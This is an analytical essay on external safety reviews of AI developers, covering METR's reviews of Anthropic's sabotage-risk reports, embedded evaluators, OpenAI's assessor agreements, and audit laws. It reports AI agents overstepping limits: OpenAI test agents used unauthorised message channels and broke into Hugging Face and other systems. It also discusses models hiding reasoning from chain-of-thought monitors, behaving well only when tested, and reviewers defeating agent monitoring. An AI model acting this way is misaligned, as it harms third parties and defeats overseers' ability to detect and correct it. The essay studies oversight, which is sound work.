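In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI published its results on 27 August. It tested, among other things, how Claude handles conflicting instructions, how easily users can talk it out of its safety rules and how often it makes up facts. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Claude did well on conflicting instructions and often declined to answer when it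 might have been wrong. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models flattered users to some degree, though o3 did not.

This exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is the closest AI developers have come to peer review as nuclear operators practise it, because the testers did the same kind of work at a comparable company. The two companies were also direct competitors, and earlier that month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. They still published criticism of each other, which is mildly encouraging.

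OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly available products. Neither company read the other's safety plans or questioned its staff, so neither could judge whether the other was well run. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

### The first review of a risk report

On 20 August 2025, a week before those results appeared, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on *sabotage risk*. This is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument and how METR checked it.

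Anthropic argued that the risk from two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways a model might cause harm, including poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself outside the company. Anthropic made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

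METR read the full text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. Several of these concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out but still act on it. A chain of thought with no suspicious reasoning would then be weak evidence that the model has no harmful goals.

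Anthropic first replied that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic had been hiding anything. It had sincerely believed something convenient about its own training, and it checked only because METR asked.

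METR still disagreed with parts of the final report. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal with almost no deliberation, without needing to write anything down, and that Anthropic's second claim therefore gave less protection than it seemed to. Anthropic also relied heavily on behavioural tests, and METR thought it had underrated *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, which could allow a model to behave well only while being tested. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR pointed out that even current models might manage this if there were no precautions.

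None of these points changed the conclusion, and METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the published issues were new, so the revisions dealt with more of the original issues than the totals suggest.

METR had less success in testing whether Anthropic's answers were true. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into each model. It acknowledged that its methods at this stage would not have worked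 against a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from the published report. The cuts were small, and METR considered them reasonable because the details would have helped competitors or people trying to misuse the models. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a description of one of the cuts that mattered to the argument. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

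### Publishing the review of the first draft

Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then the 3 March revision. It published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the first. Publishing both is a good practice that other regimes could copy, because a review of the corrected text alone doesn't show how much the host had to correct.

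METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR was much more critical of a different self-assessment. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Models now scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key question was whether the model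 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

The most reassuring answer available to employees was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher level of risk, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

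Five employees nevertheless gave other answers at first. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

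METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. One review covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct the count. In both, METR accepted the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field.

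METR was right to use what it knew, but evidence from public use takes months to accumulate and does not exist for a model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic also held a general veto over the May review but did not use it. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Four companies in one report

METR had meanwhile tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, rather than one model or one company's document. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

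METR wrote a private report for each company, and that company decided what confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

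METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of this process. Any company could have withdrawn at any time before approving its disclosures, and METR would not have told the public. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they cannot tell whether another withdrew after reading its private draft. METR also decided which redactions were important enough to mention. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

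METR says it made some of these choices because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It takes no fee, but it needs the companies to grant it access again, so it has a weaker form of the incentive that makes paid auditors lenient. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candor about the process. Letting a company drop out without disclosure is still hard to defend, since an INPO member that refused a review could not count on INPO to keep the refusal quiet.

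### Evaluators who work inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an external reviewer who works inside an AI developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. The first examples were narrow. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The reviewers found weaknesses in the monitoring at both companies.

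The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the review at OpenAI. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything, but they expected later reviews to be more open. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, which other regimes use a follow-up visit to do.

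Another, more hurried review took place that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent two days on site and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

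#### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share details of a model's design case by case when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

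Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

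These terms followed difficult negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and Anthropic became more open late in the talks. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which reviewers who work for several developers could unintentionally reveal to a rival. METR had reported two security incidents in August, though it believed the attackers had not accessed anything sensitive.

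METR is the only reviewer with these rights. Anthropic has two lower tiers of reviewer, and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Reviewers in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

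#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's training could have encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether the company would notice if they did. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce is evaluating OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

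The table sets these beside the earlier arrangements. It includes a separate METR team that studied the speed of research at Anthropic.

| Reviewer and host | Staff | Duration | Access to systems and employees | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One each | Three weeks, July to August 2026 | Internal code and documents, some technical staff, under escort | Broad public summary, OpenAI could redact, reviewers could not disclose redactions |
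| METR at Anthropic, on research speed | About 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Internal data on models, computing and staff, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, METR could say so and say whether it mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Six | From October 2026 | Similar to internal risk staff, who may talk freely, with three exclusions | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
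| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, pre-approved staff | Two public reports, redactions of confidential material, limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | – | One training run | Versions of the model saved during the run, its outputs and monitoring records | Independent publication, OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents, pre-approved staff | No public results on models used only internally |
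| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons published |

### The dispute over OpenAI's limits

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

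Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the fact, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

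The approved list is harder to justify. A reviewer learns most from employees whom managers would overlook or prefer not to suggest. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that embedded reviews have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and a reviewer who can inspect training records depends less on interviews than a visitor to a health ministry does. But records won't show warnings that employees raised informally and then dropped.

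The reviews are also narrow in scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across a developer's models, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has instead arranged several studies of whether particular safeguards work. Thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, but he welcomes the agreements as a first step.

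Mother Jones goes further and says that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Its argument would also apply to Anthropic, which chose METR and limited what METR could access, although METR has much more freedom than OpenAI's assessors.

The most serious objections came from three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. All three said that the new structure would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside reviewers negotiate for small improvements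 in access during the week he left OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but whatever the facts of this case, other employees may now hesitate to tell reviewers anything useful. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell reviewers and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

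### METR corrects Anthropic's account of its research speed

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before because its best tests of this ability were no longer very informative. When the report came out, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had not used its power to request an external review, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the company had arranged an external review itself.

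Anthropic set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes it as the point where the company makes two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development much more closely, because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public position in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

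#### What METR measured

METR's team had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before the report appeared, and stayed until 29 October. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing, headcount and the use of AI, and Anthropic's own forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews with staff, compared with one in the review a year earlier.

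METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. For Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

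Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this calculation properly, because three of the newest models were available only inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have believed that the underlying rate had not changed.

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how it was calculated. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, in which case 1.9 would be too low for October.

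METR's best guess was that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to expand its training computing faster than before. Employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated such answers with caution, as it had in May. If staff really were 12 times as productive at everything that matters, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

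#### Where the August report fell short

METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was an acceleration just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

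Readers of the public sentence would have thought the company was some way short of its threshold, and probably wouldn't have guessed 1.97. The sentence was defensible word for word, so a reviewer who checked only whether it was literally true would have passed it. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

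"Plausible" seems the right word for July. Assuming only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold, if Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate in October and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone had raised progress to about 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.6. A threshold of two falls within that range, so the evidence could not support a confident claim that Anthropic was above or below it. Anthropic's error was to express more confidence in public than it had in private.

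This is the clearest case so far of an outside review correcting an AI developer's self-assessment. In October 2025, METR's questions led to a change in a detail that did not affect the conclusion, and in May 2026 METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the evidence. This time it disputed whether Anthropic had reached the point at which its own policy required more protection. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, because it gave METR a private text that contradicted the tone of the public one, and METR could not have compared the two otherwise.

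#### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

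Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, worsening the danger that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

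The argument about a roadmap is a good one, and it would apply even to a company with no competitors. But it is also convenient for a company that has competitors, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page which motive mattered more. The argument also doesn't explain why only METR could see the evidence. A second team under the same secrecy rules could have repeated the analysis without revealing anything to competitors, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so a second team might have reached a quite different conclusion.

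## Whether AI developers face the conditions that make review work

Peer review took hold in American nuclear power because one accident threatened every plant owner, reviewers judged every plant by the same criteria, and a regulator and an insurer could make a bad result expensive. INPO also had enough people who knew the work. AI developers in late 2026 meet these conditions unevenly.

### One company's breach

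The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether AI companies suffer for one another's accidents. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards for the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the breach mainly to a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. The models exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw, and that OpenAI's staff didn't know about the break-in for several days.

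A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account at a third service.

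Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Politicians treated the breach as a problem with the whole industry. Representative Houchin cited the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Houchin supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would regulate every large developer. Members of Congress introduced two other bills on frontier AI in the same week. The National's *Risky bet* (2026) lists users' trust in AI among the losers, but offers no survey to support this.

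This legislation, however, was already under way before the breach. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a draft on 4 June that required outside audits. On 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Bloomberg reported that the government was considering a new watchdog for AI models. The breach probably made existing plans more urgent.

Some companies also found the breach useful. Hugging Face tried to investigate it with leading American models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia and 36 other companies then formed an alliance to share open security tools, and Nvidia presented the breach as a reason such tools are needed. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance.

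Many of the same companies also signed an open letter urging the government not to ban openly available models, and OpenAI and Google added their names later. They evidently thought they had a shared stake, because one company's accident could bring restrictions on the others. But fear of regulation led them to lobby, whereas after Three Mile Island it led the nuclear utilities to agree to inspect one another.

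AI developers could also profit from a rival's accident, because they sell similar products to customers who can switch quickly. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they couldn't gain customers from Three Mile Island. In an invented example, an accident at one of five equal developers costs each of them $500 million because some customers give up on AI. If another $1 billion of business moves from the developer that had the accident to its four rivals, each rival gains $250 million and is still $250 million worse off. If $3 billion moves, each rival gains $750 million and comes out $250 million ahead.

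AI companies therefore seem to share the risk of a disaster large enough to provoke a ban or a general loss of trust, but much less of the risk of ordinary failures. Having few leading developers helps make review work, because each would bear a large part of any industry-wide loss. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, estimates that the Act's highest tier would cover roughly five companies.

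### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing practice among the 12 on each criterion.

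| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy other industries. They have no such example to copy when estimating how likely an AI system is to escape its developer's control, so a score of only 39% for even the best practices in risk analysis is less surprising.

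The wording of the frameworks is the biggest problem for a reviewer. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and then continuing. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several compare their risk with their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their frameworks.

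Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit. An external reviewer can work without internal auditors, but must then gather information that independent oversight staff at a nuclear plant would already have recorded. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%.

The percentages should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague framework would score worse than one that broke its detailed promises. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos, who also worked on this study. A company might also reasonably keep its wording flexible while the technology is changing. But the evidence on wording doesn't depend much on the scoring, and the study quotes the text behind each score.

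A common standard would solve part of this problem. The US government has been preparing one, and by late July 2026 it had shown a draft to the leading developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not see the draft, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A coalition was still asking for its publication in September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). INPO, by contrast, keeps its ratings private but shares its criteria with every member. Reviewers at other companies can't use a standard that only the largest companies have seen, and outsiders can't judge whether it is strict enough.

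### What the law requires

American and European rules on external review range from binding law to a promise with no penalty.

| Measure | Status | External review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | Outsiders test models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Law | None required | $1 million per violation |
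| New York | Law | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Law | Compliance audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Compliance audit every year, plus adequacy assessments of the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator | None |

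The EU AI Act binds companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. They can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test models, but it exempts a developer whose model resembles one already shown to be safe enough, or who has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026.

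California requires large developers to publish a framework covering both internal use and public release of their models. The state can fine developers that break their framework, although Stelling and colleagues say the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. New York initially passed a measure similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither New York nor California now requires an independent audit.

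In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start a year later. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must see unredacted versions of what the company has published, though Wilson Sonsini notes that the company can impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. Staff can report problems anonymously and get monthly updates on what the company has done in response. This could help a reviewer, because an employee's complaint would leave a record even if the company left that employee off the interview list.

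The Illinois audit is only a compliance review. Because of how most companies word their plans, an honest auditor could pass a company whose plan would not prevent a disaster. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI safety auditors have barely begun to agree on such standards, a process that financial auditors have had decades to work through.

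### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It separates compliance from adequacy more clearly than any of the laws already in force. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

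The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give this verifier strong rights to see unredacted records and systems and to talk to staff. She would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the report first. She would also have to describe any important limit on what she could examine.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why that last duty matters. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The alert that OpenAI's staff decided not to act on came ten days before that period. The reviewers could therefore study in detail how the agents carried out the attack, but their remit excluded a decision that might have prevented it.

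The bill also has weaknesses. It defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that might cure several diseases could pass with a risk that nobody would accept from a less useful one. A safety reviewer would also have to estimate economic and medical benefits, which she may know very little about.

The developer would also choose its own auditor and verifier, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The bill bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. A verifier would lose her licence if models she had approved had inadequate safeguards, unless she had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored her advice. This gives her a reason not to be lenient, but somebody has to discover the weakness first,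 and the bill's summary describes no second team to repeat her work.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted licensed verifiers, argues that competition among them will improve their methods. That may happen, but Short and Toffel reviewed research on commercial auditors and found that competition tends to make auditors more lenient. Verifiers will compete on quality only if developers want strict verifiers, or if the government checks verifiers' work well enough to remove lenient ones.

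The government's main power under the bill would be to issue an emergency order restricting or suspending a model. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, when a verifier finds a serious gap but no immediate danger. That seems right, because regulators in older industries such as nuclear power can order repairs long before an accident is imminent.

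The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form, which would have overridden the state laws, including the Illinois audits. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve stronger state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The full text was still unavailable on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

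Outside audits have wider support than the rest of the bill. OpenAI backs them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates both favour them. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican remains president.

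### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that it has no legal force.

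The internal team would fill the gap in internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. Reports to independent directors could also matter, as INPO's decision to approach Peach Bottom's board did. But The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes the accord as thin on details. A company could appoint a friendly evaluator, limit the evaluation to one safeguard and still comply. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event without signing.

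The accord may matter more as a step towards law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that signed will find it harder to tell Congress that independent audits are impossible.

### Fines, insurers and customers

Even the binding penalties are small for the largest developers. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue earns in less than two hours. The EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would be $150 million for that company, or about 11 days of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that continued for 100 days could cost $100 million. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, less than the $13.7 million the company earns daily, but a wilful violation would also be a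 crime.

Bad publicity may hurt a company more than the fine. Illinois has rules on publishing the audit reports, and a report that a company broke its own safety promises could worry customers, employees and other governments. Countries on the FATF's grey list lose capital through similar publicity, though banks and investors took years to learn what the list meant.

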